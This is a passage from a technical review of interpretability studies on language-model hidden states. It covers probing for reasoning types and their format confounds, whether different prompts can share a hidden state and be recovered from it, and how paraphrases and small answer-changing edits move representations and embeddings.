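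The researchers then looked for simpler explanations. A probe for the dataset necessarily also scored 100%, because each dataset supplied exactly one kind of reasoning. A probe limited to the two datasets with four options was still almost perfect, so it must detect more than the number of options. The paper also reports that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is puzzling because it should be able to reach 66.7%. Two options always mean abduction, and choosing the same one of the other two kinds for every four-option question is right half the time.

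The main test used linear regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. A probe trained on what remained after subtracting these predictions scored about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation.

They also tried steering the model on at most 15 questions it had answered wrongly, by shifting its hidden states from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for random shifts of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

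### Why the fall to chance was built in

The dataset label divides the 750 questions in exactly the same way as the reasoning label, and this decides the outcome of the regression. For a question from dataset k, a regression on the label alone predicts the dataset's average state mₖ. The remainder is

rᵢ = hᵢ − mₖ

so the remainders of each dataset average to zero. Adding the other two features doesn't change this. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions a little, but with 250 questions per dataset the effect is tiny. A linear probe relies on directions in which the group averages differ, and there are practically none left. The best that logistic regression can do is to set its weights to about zero and guess.

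The score would have dropped to chance no matter what separated the groups. Suppose one entry of the hidden state was 1 for deduction and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. The regression would still have predicted this entry perfectly from the dataset label and removed it.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset label may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work. Response length is also a doubtful choice, because it depends on the model as well as the prompt. If a model writes longer answers to deductive questions, it may do so because it represents them as deductive.

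The steering result is too small to settle the matter. With at most 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one question. The chosen direction would also have had to beat all 20 random directions to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

Another test compared the model's written reasoning with three short descriptions, one for each type of task. The closest description was the right one in 42.5% of cases, which Sahoo and colleagues take as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three. But guessing would be right about a third of the time, and over several hundred answers, chance would not normally produce a rate as high as 42.5%. The match may also be weak because the descriptions are crude.

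The study shows that the original 100% result was no evidence of separate representations for deduction, induction and abduction, since any consistent difference between the datasets could have produced it. But the regression doesn't show that format was the difference responsible. When each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, we can't tell from the data whether the result comes from the format or the reasoning.

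### One circuit in fifteen formats

Writing the same problem in several formats can help separate the effects of format and content. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with logic circuits in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*. Logic circuits are networks of gates, such as AND and OR, that turn input signals into outputs. Each circuit had five or six inputs and 12 to 16 gates, and the model had to work out how many outputs would change if one input flipped. The researchers wrote every problem in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean formulas and a matrix of connections.

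In the final layer of Qwen3-32B, differences between formats accounted for 96.8% of the variance in hidden states, and the silhouette score for grouping by format was 0.93. Differences between circuits could account for at most the remaining 3.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the geometry depends mostly on how a question is written and little on what it asks.

Much of this probably comes from averaging the hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt. The format share was already 97.8% at layer 0, before any attention or feed-forward step. At that point a prompt's average depends only on which tokens it contains and how often. "AND(A, B), OR(B, C)" and "OR(A, B), AND(B, C)" describe different circuits, but if the model splits both into the same tokens, their layer-0 averages are identical. The formats use different symbols throughout. Their average prompt lengths range from about 250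 to 2,000 tokens, and each published example opens with a sentence that names its format.

The last layer may also favour format, because its state at each position is used to predict the next token, which within a prompt often depends on the format's syntax. But the share was already 97.8% at layer 0, compared with 95.0% at layer 32, so the last layer can't have created the pattern. Yang and colleagues averaged over tokens at every layer they report, so their figures don't show how much format matters at the final prompt position.

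Although only a small share was left for content, the model still had information about each circuit. With Boolean formulas, Qwen3-32B answered every question correctly after writing roughly 1,000 tokens of working, which it couldn't have done without that information.

Accuracy depended heavily on format. It was 89% for plain English and 12.5% for a trace of signals moving through the circuit. Yang and colleagues take this gap as support for their view that the format limits how well a model can use what it has learned. However, at least one format loses information. In the published example of a compact notation, N stands for NOT, NAND and NOR, so a reader can't tell a NAND gate from a NOR gate.

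A more informative test would subtract each format's average hidden state and then check whether the model's states for the same circuit are similar across formats. The states for all 15 versions of a circuit could share a component that is small compared with the differences between formats.

### Positions and step-to-step changes

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used subtraction to remove whatever stays constant in a text. They had GPT-5 write arguments with 30 different logical forms, each 8 to 16 steps long. Every form appeared in versions on 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models under study only read these arguments.

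For each step t, the researchers averaged the final-layer states of its tokens. This gives a position yₜ, and the change from one step to the next is

Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

If each position is the sum of a constant part, such as the text's language, and a part that depends on the step, the constant part cancels. The researchers also used three successive positions to calculate the path's curvature, which is how sharply it bends at each step. The table gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B.

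| What the texts have in common | Cosine of positions | Cosine of changes | Correlation of curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The positions of the hidden states mainly reflect language. Texts that share a topic are only slightly closer in position than texts that share a logical form, and both similarities are low partly because most of these texts are in different languages. The changes in hidden state are most similar between texts that share a logical form, although the cosine similarity is still small, at 0.17. Five other Qwen and Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave the same ranking. A study that compared only positions would have found that these models group texts by language and hardly at all by logical form.

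Because the texts vary in topic and language, shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the similar changes. Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the steps of each argument. The cosine similarity between changes in texts with the same form then dropped to 0.02, while positions stayed about as similar as before. Containing the same steps is therefore not enough to make the changes similar.

However, shuffling can't show that the common element is logic, because it would remove any similarity between matching steps. The third step of one text would no longer correspond to the third step of another. All versions of an argument come from one template, and their matching steps may share features other than logic. For example, they may all be conditional sentences or unusually long, and these features could survive translation.

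### Puzzles matched on appearance

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, keeping the format fixed and varying the operation. It uses puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is unrelated to ARC-Challenge. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. A program built 1,600 puzzles by combining a layout (the objects on the grid), a selector (which of them to change) and an action, such as recolouring or moving them. All prompts had the same structure, so neither the dataset nor the prompt format can explain differences between the actions.

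The researchers read the hidden state at the end of the third example, before the model had seen the grid it had to transform. They averaged this state over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. To measure the grouping, they counted how often a puzzle was closer to one with the same action than to one with a different action. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

In Qwen3.5-27B, early layers grouped the puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action then rose to 73.4% at layer 39, compared with 62.5% for layout. Three other models showed the same shift, with peaks of 68% to 70% for action.

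Puzzles with the same action may look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the test using only pairs of comparison puzzles with the same type of layout and similar visual features, including grid size, the mix of colours and the number of cells that change. Under the strictest matching, which covered both input and output grids, the score at the peak dropped only from 73.4% to 71.6%. A comparison based on visual features alone scored about 60%. The matching reduced the grouping by action much more in early and late layers, so those layers seem to depend more on appearance.

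These controls rule out the measured visual properties as the main cause of the grouping at its peak, but they may not cover everything visible in the grids. For instance, if the action is to paint objects in a checkerboard pattern, the output grids in the prompt contain checkerboards, which a count of colours would miss.

The grouping is also much looser than the clusters in the circuit study. More than a quarter of the comparisons went the other way, even though averaging over eight sets of examples had removed many details of individual prompts. Mondorf and colleagues stress that they did not test whether the model uses this structure. Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten test grids for only 23% of the puzzles, so the grouping by action doesn't mean the model can apply the rules reliably.

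### Telling words and text-only baselines

Most types of question can't be assembled from interchangeable parts, and their wording reveals their type. One remedy is to leave out the revealing words, as Keeman (2026) did in *Whether, Not Which*, which studied emotions instead of task types. He wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words like "devastated", placing each of eight emotions in three different topics. One scene described a table set for two with an untouched plate and a small urn. In all six models he tested, a probe still separated the emotional scenes perfectly from neutral ones on the same topics. Classifying the eight emotions was 1% to 7% less accurate than with texts that contained emotion words, so those words helped distinguish one emotion from another but weren't necessary for detecting that a scene was emotional.

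Words that give away the category are harder to remove for task types, because a prompt has to convey the task somehow. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* instead measured how well a classifier could do from the wording alone. It used eight MMLU subjects that rely on knowledge, such as anatomy and prehistory, and eight that rely on reasoning, such as formal logic and college mathematics. Each subject supplied 100 questions in the same four-option format, which rules out layout as an explanation. Length still differed, with knowledge questions averaging 179 tokens and reasoning questions 135 in one model.

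The probe had to classify questions from subjects that were absent from its training data. Otherwise, it could learn which label went with each subject, even if the labels were meaningless. As a check, the subjects were split into two halves by alphabetical order. When every subject appeared in both training and test data, a probe on OLMo 3 7B predicted the half with an F1 score of 0.802, where guessing gives about 0.5. With whole subjects held out, the score fell to 0.574, which was not significantly above chance. Sahoo and colleagues could not have run this check because they had only one dataset for each kind of reasoning.

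For the real division into knowledge and reasoning, probes passed the held-out test in all five models, so recognising familiar subjects can't explain their success. But a classifier that saw only the prompt text did almost as well. When both classifiers had 64 features and the same training procedure, the text alone scored 0.755 and the hidden states scored between 0.773 and 0.825. The researchers repeated this comparison for every way of dividing the 16 subjects into two groups of eight. Depending on the model, the hidden states' advantage over the text was at least as large in 18% to 44% of these divisions as in the real one.

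Whatever a model represents about the task must come from the text, so the model can still represent the task when a text-only baseline scores well. A strong baseline score means only that a successful probe doesn't show that the model computes anything beyond the wording.

The study also ran a milder version of Sahoo and colleagues' regression, removing features of the wording but not the label itself. Scores fell by 11 to 19 points, to between 0.61 and 0.70, and no longer met the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01. The design did not guarantee this drop, because the wording features don't coincide with the two groups, but they do correlate with them, so the regression may still have removed some genuine signal.

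Even after this step, a probe could identify which of the 16 subjects a question came from, with F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.96, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. Topic was therefore much easier to recover than a general difference between knowledge and reasoning.

That general difference may still exist, because the adjusted probe can miss large differences. The researchers tested the probe by adding artificial differences between two arbitrary groups of subjects to the hidden states of OLMo 3 7B. It missed every difference of up to two standard deviations and half of the differences of four standard deviations.

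## Whether two different questions can receive the same hidden state

If two questions had exactly the same hidden state, no probe of that state could tell them apart, and neither could any part of the model that received only that state. Some steps inside a transformer can give the same output for different inputs. For example, attention takes weighted averages, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. Some prompts might therefore end in the same state.

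*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, there is zero probability that any two different prompts share the same last-layer state at the final prompt position. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and it assumes a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. Every operation in the network must be real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness that rules out activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. Training must start from random weights with a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and take a finite number of gradient steps of limited size.

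### Why exact collisions have probability zero

The proof starts with two fixed prompts, s and s′. If r(s, θ) is the state that a model with weights θ computes for s, the squared distance between the two states is

D(θ) = ‖r(s, θ) − r(s′, θ)‖²

The two prompts receive the same hidden state if D(θ) = 0. Because D is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Similarly, a curve on a sheet of paper has no area, so a random point on the paper has probability zero of landing on it.

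Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. If the last tokens differ, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the final state is the last token's starting vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head copy information from the first difference to the final position. Because the number of prompts is finite, the weights that make any pair collide still have zero total volume, so random starting weights avoid them.

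With probability one, training doesn't create collisions either. The researchers show that a gradient step can bend and stretch the space of weights, but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set with none, such as the set of weights that cause collisions. Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

### The search for collisions

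The researchers also looked for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, and compared all roughly 5 billion pairs. No two prompts had the same state at any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions.

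But some of the distances were small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.620 in the last. These figures are well above 0.000001, the distance below which the researchers would have counted a collision, but rounding errors can be too. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 50 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats. On average, the two formats produced states for the same prompt that were 0.002 apart in the first layer and 0.93 in the last.

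Distances in different models aren't directly comparable, because one model's states may be longer vectors than another's. Still, the closest pairs of prompts may be no further apart than two computations of the same prompt, which can differ because of rounding error. In TinyLlama, this error was below 1.3% of the state's length in every layer and never changed the first generated token.

### Recovering the prompt from its states

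If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to work backwards from states to prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, does this using the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces the observed state. It keeps that token and finds each later one in the same way. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts, whereas trying every possible prompt could take Vᵀ.

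SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds on average because it uses gradients to choose which token to try next, whereas trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also reconstructed input from GPT-2's last-layer states and concluded that these states are as sensitive as the text itself.

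Neither study shows that anyone can recover a question from the hidden state at the final prompt position alone. SIPIT uses a separate state for each token, and each state only has to identify one token, given the ones before it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the final state identifies the whole prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

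### Long sequences whose states converge

An earlier result seems to conflict with the theorem. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that the final states of some pairs of different sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, which they call representational collapse. In each pair, the second sequence is the first with its last token repeated. The proof assumes that the effect of a token's position fades with distance.

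When two sequences differ only by an extra copy of the last token, their final hidden states converge as the sequences get longer. Attention weights always add up to 1, so each token in a long sequence gets only a small weight, and one more copy hardly changes the average. Both sequences also end in the same token, so their final positions start from the same vector.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a sequence consists of a 0 followed by k ones, and that the final position takes the plain average of all the digits. The average is k/(k + 1). Adding another 1 changes it by

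(k + 1)/(k + 2) − k/(k + 1) = 1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

The distance is about 0.0076 for k = 10 and 0.0004 for k = 50. It shrinks towards zero as k grows, as in the collapse result, but never reaches it. The two sequences therefore remain distinct, as in the injectivity theorem, which only rules out a distance of exactly zero.

### What rounding changes

The theorem treats weights and states as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart. In the example, bfloat16 stores the averages for 10 and 11 ones as 0.910 and 0.918, but it stores those for 50 and 51 ones as the same number, 0.980.

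Barbero and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden states of such pairs in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. When the prompt asked how many ones were in a row of ones, the distance was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. The distance fell more slowly with random digits. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Google's Gemini 1.5 made mistakes on similar strings. When asked for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a single zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. The researchers measured hidden states in Gemma, not Gemini, so collapse is only a possible explanation. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, but the right answer was always zero, so the hint may have revealed the answer.

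Ordinary prompts rarely differ only in the length of a run of identical tokens. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts grew with length at first and then levelled off. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports that the distance per differing token tends to shrink in longer prompts. But it compared random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position, so dividing by the number of differing tokens would shrink the result even if the distance itself stayed the same.

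The same paper tested how coarsely hidden states must be rounded before ordinary prompts collide, using 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No two prompts had the same state in bfloat16 or after rounding to 8 bits per entry. At 4 bits, which allow only 16 values per entry, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but such models can still compute hidden states at higher precision.

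von Strauss also derives a safe limit for rounding. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each of a state's d entries by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole state by at most √d · δ/2. Two states at a distance m can't merge as long as

δ < m / √d

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per state, so √d is 64. For the smallest last-layer distance of 0.620, any step below about 0.0097 is safe.

In bfloat16, some of all the possible prompts must share a hidden state. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits can take at most 2^65,536 values. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Almost all of these prompts are meaningless strings, so this matters little for ordinary questions.

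### Numbers and rare words that stay close

Hidden states can also be very close in short, ordinary sentences. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters sentences that differed in a single token, which was a word such as "their" or "there", a number such as 1847, 1849 or 1851, or a rare term such as "ibuprofen" or "acetaminophen". For all three kinds, the paper describes the average distance between the two tokens' hidden states as "near-zero" in most layers. The distance grew towards the end of the network, but the hidden states for numbers remained close even in the final layer.

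One likely cause is that rare tokens appear too rarely for the model to learn good starting vectors. By the paper's estimate, the rarest occur about 1,700 times in 200 billion tokens of training text, and the most common about 1.7 billion times. When two tokens also appear in the same context, attention adds the same information to both.

A small gap between two hidden states limits how far apart the next feed-forward network's outputs can be. If the network magnifies gaps by at most a factor L, two states δ apart produce outputs at most Lδ apart. If the correct outputs are C apart, at least one actual output must be off by at least (C − Lδ)/2.

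Jaiswal and colleagues' own measurements show that the intermediate layers did not erase the distinction between the two sentences, although they write that once these layers erase a distinction, all later computation has lost it. Everything before the changed token is the same in both sentences, so the larger gap in the last layers can only have grown out of the small gap in earlier ones. Part of this growth may be due to scale, because von Strauss found that hidden-state vectors get longer with depth in Llama and Qwen models.

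As a remedy, Jaiswal and colleagues built models that add a vector for the token's identity again in every layer. This increased the distances, especially for numbers, and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 61.4% to as much as 63.7%. The extra vectors also give the model more parameters, so the gain may not come from the larger distances.

Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, link arithmetic errors to numbers having similar representations. They let attention in each layer draw on information from all earlier layers, which raised accuracy on expressions with six numbers from 41.3% to 71.6%. In their language models, the same change made similar words easier to tell apart in the vectors that attention passes between positions, but sometimes harder in the hidden states. The improvement in arithmetic is therefore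 weak evidence that similar hidden states caused the errors.

### Different answers require a difference somewhere

A model that reliably answers 42 to 17 + 25 and 43 to 17 + 26 must have different hidden states for them somewhere, because identical states lead to identical further computation. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) prove the general version for any learned representation in *Beyond Task Success*. If two inputs share a state but need different answers, no decoder (a fixed procedure for turning a state into an answer) can get both right from that state alone. Adding randomness to the decoder would not help, because it would still answer 42 with the same probability for both questions.

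The argument doesn't cover questions with the same answer, such as 17 + 25 and 20 + 22, but injectivity does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends injectivity to the model's output, so in exact arithmetic even these two prompts would give slightly different probabilities for the next token.

Two different questions may not need different hidden states at the final prompt position. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the answers 42 and 43 both begin with 4, so the same state at the equals sign would be enough for both questions. The states need to differ only when the model writes the second digit, and by then it can use the question again. A model that writes out its reasoning first may likewise begin both answers with the same words.

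### What the final position can leave out

As Gerasimov and colleagues note, a recurrent network compresses all past tokens into a single state, whereas a transformer can attend to them directly. For a middle layer of a transformer, the decoder in the argument above is the rest of the network, which can use the states at every position. The states for "17 + 25 =" and "17 + 26 =" must therefore differ at at least one position, and a difference at the second number is enough. This is why the model that Mamidanna and colleagues modified could still add correctly, even though its final position contained no information about the particular numbers until halfway through the network.

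The last layer is the only one where the next token depends on the final position alone. The hidden state at that position has to determine the next token, which usually takes much less information than the whole question contains.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from a single hidden state. He froze a language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from that state. For 16-token web texts, the second network got about 35% of the tokens right with both a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-0.6B. For 512-token texts, it got 5% to 6% right, hardly more than the 4.7% for a small untrained transformer.

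This is compatible with injectivity, because a state can be unique to one question even if the question can't be read from it. A checksum, for example, identifies a file for most practical purposes, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information is not the reason probes fail. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the model may be no more able to use the information than the probe is. Badger also capped the computing time for training the second network, so an attempt with more computing time might recover more.

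Badger trained a small transformer specifically to pack 256-token texts into one vector and reconstruct them, and it got 95% of the tokens right. This suggests that vector size is not the main obstacle to keeping questions distinct. Training on next-token prediction does little to encourage such compression, because the model can still access the whole text through attention, and a few earlier tokens are usually enough to predict the next one.

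## How far hidden states move when a question changes slightly

Two different questions almost always have different hidden states, but so do two wordings of the same question. If hidden states depend more on what a question asks than on how someone words it, an answer-changing edit, such as replacing 25 with 26 in "17 + 25", should move the state further than a paraphrase does. For a question q, a paraphrase p and an answer-changing edit e, the test is whether

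‖h(e) − h(q)‖ > ‖h(p) − h(q)‖

Comparing these movements with the gap between tasks also requires measuring the distance from q to questions of other types, at the same layer and position. No study seems to have reported all three distances. Azizian and colleagues compared datasets, and right answers with wrong ones, but not individual questions. Yan and colleagues measured how much variance the task and the current token explain, so the unexplained variance mixes differences between questions with differences in wording. Wu and Varshney compared clusters of tasks with clusters of questions, but at the question's own word, where one would expect questions to separate well.

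### Rewordings measured against the distance between questions

Shi, Li and colleagues come closest to the full test in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026), because they compare how far rewording a question moves its hidden state with the distance between questions of the same type. They used 2,592 factual questions of 21 types, such as asking for someone's native language, and 1,819 maths problems. For each question they made versions with the same answer but a different wording, format, context or language. They gave all 76,766 prompts to 16 open models and took the hidden states at the final prompt position in the last quarter of the layers. Before comparing the states, they used a linear map to bring those from different layers into a common space.

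Most of the movement was the same for every question. For each kind of change, Shi and colleagues fitted a single transformation (a shift, a rotation and a change of scale) to move the altered states back to the originals. On questions not used for the fitting, it removed 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared movement, which left about a fifth to a quarter of the movement when measured as unsquared distance. Translating a question into French may therefore move its state a long way without bringing it closer to the state of any other French question.

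The researchers then divided the remaining movement by the median distance between two questions of the same type. If the result is d, their stability score is

score = 1 / (1 + d)

A score of 0.5 means that changing how a question was presented moved the hidden state as far as the typical distance between two different questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.302 to 0.638 for factual questions, with nine of the 16 models below 0.5, and from 0.561 to 0.796 for maths problems.

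Hidden states can score low and still keep individual questions distinct. Shi and colleagues fitted one transformation for all factual questions, so if a rewording shifts only the questions about native languages, that shift counts as instability. They also ranked the distances between questions of one type and compared the rankings across presentations. For factual questions, the average rank correlation was between 0.795 and 0.923, depending on the model, so questions of one type largely kept their positions relative to each other, even when the whole group moved.

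In three models, the researchers also replaced each question with one of similar length and the same type, but about a different subject and with a different answer. This changed the stability score more than rewordings and added prefixes did (0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27). But replacing the whole subject is a bigger change than replacing 25 with 26. The comparison also uses scores corrected for shared movement. Without that correction, a rewording might well have moved the state further than a new subject did.

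Shi and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these differences affect the answer. They gave the model a reworded question and replaced the state at its final position with one from the original wording, or with one from a different question of the same type. At 40% to 50% of the network's depth, the model gave the right answer in 38% of cases with the state from the original wording and 36% with the state from the other question. In the last quarter of the network, the figures were 87% and 7%.

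The near-tie in the middle layers fits Hendel and colleagues' finding that a state from one question can replace the state from another question of the same task. By the last quarter of the layers, the state largely determines the answer, so distances there may reflect differences between answers as much as between questions.

Distances between questions also change with depth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in the early layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the last-token states of different questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for questions where information about the subject reached the last token, and to about 0.5 where little of it did. A researcher who measured the effect of small edits to a question in the early layers would therefore find these questions close together, whatever the edit.

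### Near misses in text embeddings

Much of the evidence on small edits comes from text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search rather than generate answers. Some began as language models, but developers trained them further to place related texts close together. An embedding that ignores a number may still be good enough for finding documents on a topic, so its failures don't show that a model also ignores the number when it has to answer the question.

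*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an investor held 20% in one answer and 5% in the other. A model passed if its vector for the question was closer to its vector for the right answer than to its vector for the wrong one.

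The average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. Models built from large language models averaged 0.56, and older encoders averaged 0.51. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number. It was 0.62 for numbers such as 0.8 but no better than guessing for four-digit integers.

This test is harder than detecting that two numbers differ. The vectors for 20% and 5% could be far apart without the vector for 20% being closer to the one for "over 15%". To pass, a model has to represent the numbers so that cosine similarity reflects whether one is greater than another. The low scores show that the models rarely do this, though the vectors may still encode the numbers.

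Another set of edits shows how little an embedding can move when a problem changes. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians make small changes to 279 competition problems so that the answer changed. The original method still works on one set of altered problems but not on the other. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at a round table sat in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a specific order and each has to sit next to the previous presenter, which lowers the probability to 1/36.

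The researchers then used an OpenAI embedding model to search for the original of each altered problem among all 279. They scored the search by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second and so on. The score was 0.995 when the original method still worked and 0.986 when it didn't, so almost every altered problem was closer to its original than to any other problem. The embeddings separate individual problems of one broad type very well, but an edit that changes the answer, or even the whole method, moves them very little compared with the distance between problems.

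*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) examines MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark that compares such edits directly with paraphrases. An embedding model must find a rewritten copy of a maths problem among 117,088 documents. A language model wrote the copy and three near misses, which are small edits of the original that change the problem. In the hardest version, the copy is heavily reworded, and no public model the researchers tested ranked it first more than 1% of the time.

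The design of the benchmark largely determines this result. A near miss shares almost all its words with the original problem, while the correct copy shares few. Any model that relies on wording will therefore rank the near misses first, and a single near miss ranked above the correct copy keeps it out of first place. The easier versions of the benchmark use the same documents, so copies of the problem that were reworded less can also rank above the correct one. The result shows that a small answer-changing edit moves these embeddings less than a thorough rewording does, but the rewording also changes much more of the text.

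The same kind of model does much better when there are no near misses. Habibullah and colleagues collected olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages. Without extra training, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the same problem in another language first for 84.73% of queries, compared with 0.00% on the hardest version of the benchmark. The duplicates may be somewhat easier to match than they look, because the researchers found them partly through shared formulas, which survive translation.

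Extra training can make an embedding more sensitive to small edits. After training on reworded problems and near misses that it had to reject, the model ranked the heavily reworded copy first for about 10% of queries and in the top five for 60%. But it scored 15.79 points lower on cross-language duplicates than it did when trained on the reworded problems alone.

### Two sentences read apart and together

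*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested models that generate text while controlling for word overlap. (This Deng was not involved in the numeracy test.) The main data came from PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, and others differ in meaning, as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" do. Deng selected paraphrases and non-paraphrases with about the same overlap, then tested how well the hidden state at the last token could be used to distinguish them. The score was the AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair gets a higher rating than a random non-paraphrase pair, which is 0.5 for guessing.

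When the model processed the two sentences separately, the cosine similarity of their states gave an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.61 in Llama 3, Mistral and the larger Qwen2.5 models. When it processed both in one prompt, a linear probe on the last token reached 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one lowered the probe's AUC to about 0.5, so the probe had not just learned the prompt's layout.

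Deng also trained a linear probe on the two separate states placed end to end, and treats its near-chance score as evidence that the separate states don't contain the answer. But this probe could hardly have succeeded. It gives each sentence a score and adds the two scores:

rating = w · h₁ + v · h₂

Suppose sentences A and B have paraphrases A′ and B′. The probe's ratings of the two correct pairs, A with A′ and B with B′, have the same sum as its ratings of the two incorrect pairs, A with B′ and B with A′. The probe therefore can't rate both correct pairs above both incorrect ones, no matter how much information the states contain.

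Other results are better evidence. A probe that received the products and differences of the two states' entries could have detected a match, but it scored only 0.51 to 0.62. A small neural network trained on 49,000 pairs scored 0.72 to 0.75 from the two states. Another network that could use the states at every token scored 0.68 to 0.70 for most models and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B. So some of the information is present when the model processes the sentences separately, but it is much harder to extract than from the joint prompt, where the probe needed only about 1,200 pairs.

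When two sentences are in the same prompt, attention from the second to the first lets the model compare them word by word. A small distance between their hidden states when each is processed separately therefore doesn't mean that the model can't distinguish them.

Deng ran a similar test on real questions from Quora. Each question appeared twice, once with a duplicate and once with a different question that had about the same word overlap. This is close to testing paraphrases against answer-changing edits. When the two questions were processed separately, cosine similarity between their hidden states gave an AUC of 0.58 to 0.62 in seven models, only slightly better than chance (0.5). Putting both questions in one prompt gave 0.80 to 0.83.

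Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, found the opposite. Across their dataset, a question's hidden state was clearly closer to those of its paraphrases than to those of the most similarly worded other questions. For example, they compared a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in the fashion industry with a paraphrase and with a similarly worded question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. The paraphrase shared less wording with the original (0.35 against 0.60 on a standard overlap score), but its last-token hidden state was more similar (a cosine of 0.98 against 0.93).

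The two findings are compatible because the studies used different kinds of near miss. The question about Watson differs in both subject and field, so a state that reflects only the topic could distinguish it. In Deng's PAWS-X pairs, both sentences have the same topic and nearly the same words, but the words fit together differently. Replacing 25 with 26 in an addition also keeps the topic, so Liu and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that such an edit would move the state further than a paraphrase.

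Separating subjects is enough for some purposes. Liu and colleagues store corrections to a model's knowledge and apply the one whose stored question has the hidden state nearest to the new question's. They report that most paraphrases still lead to the right correction after many edits.

### Harmless edits that change the model's answer

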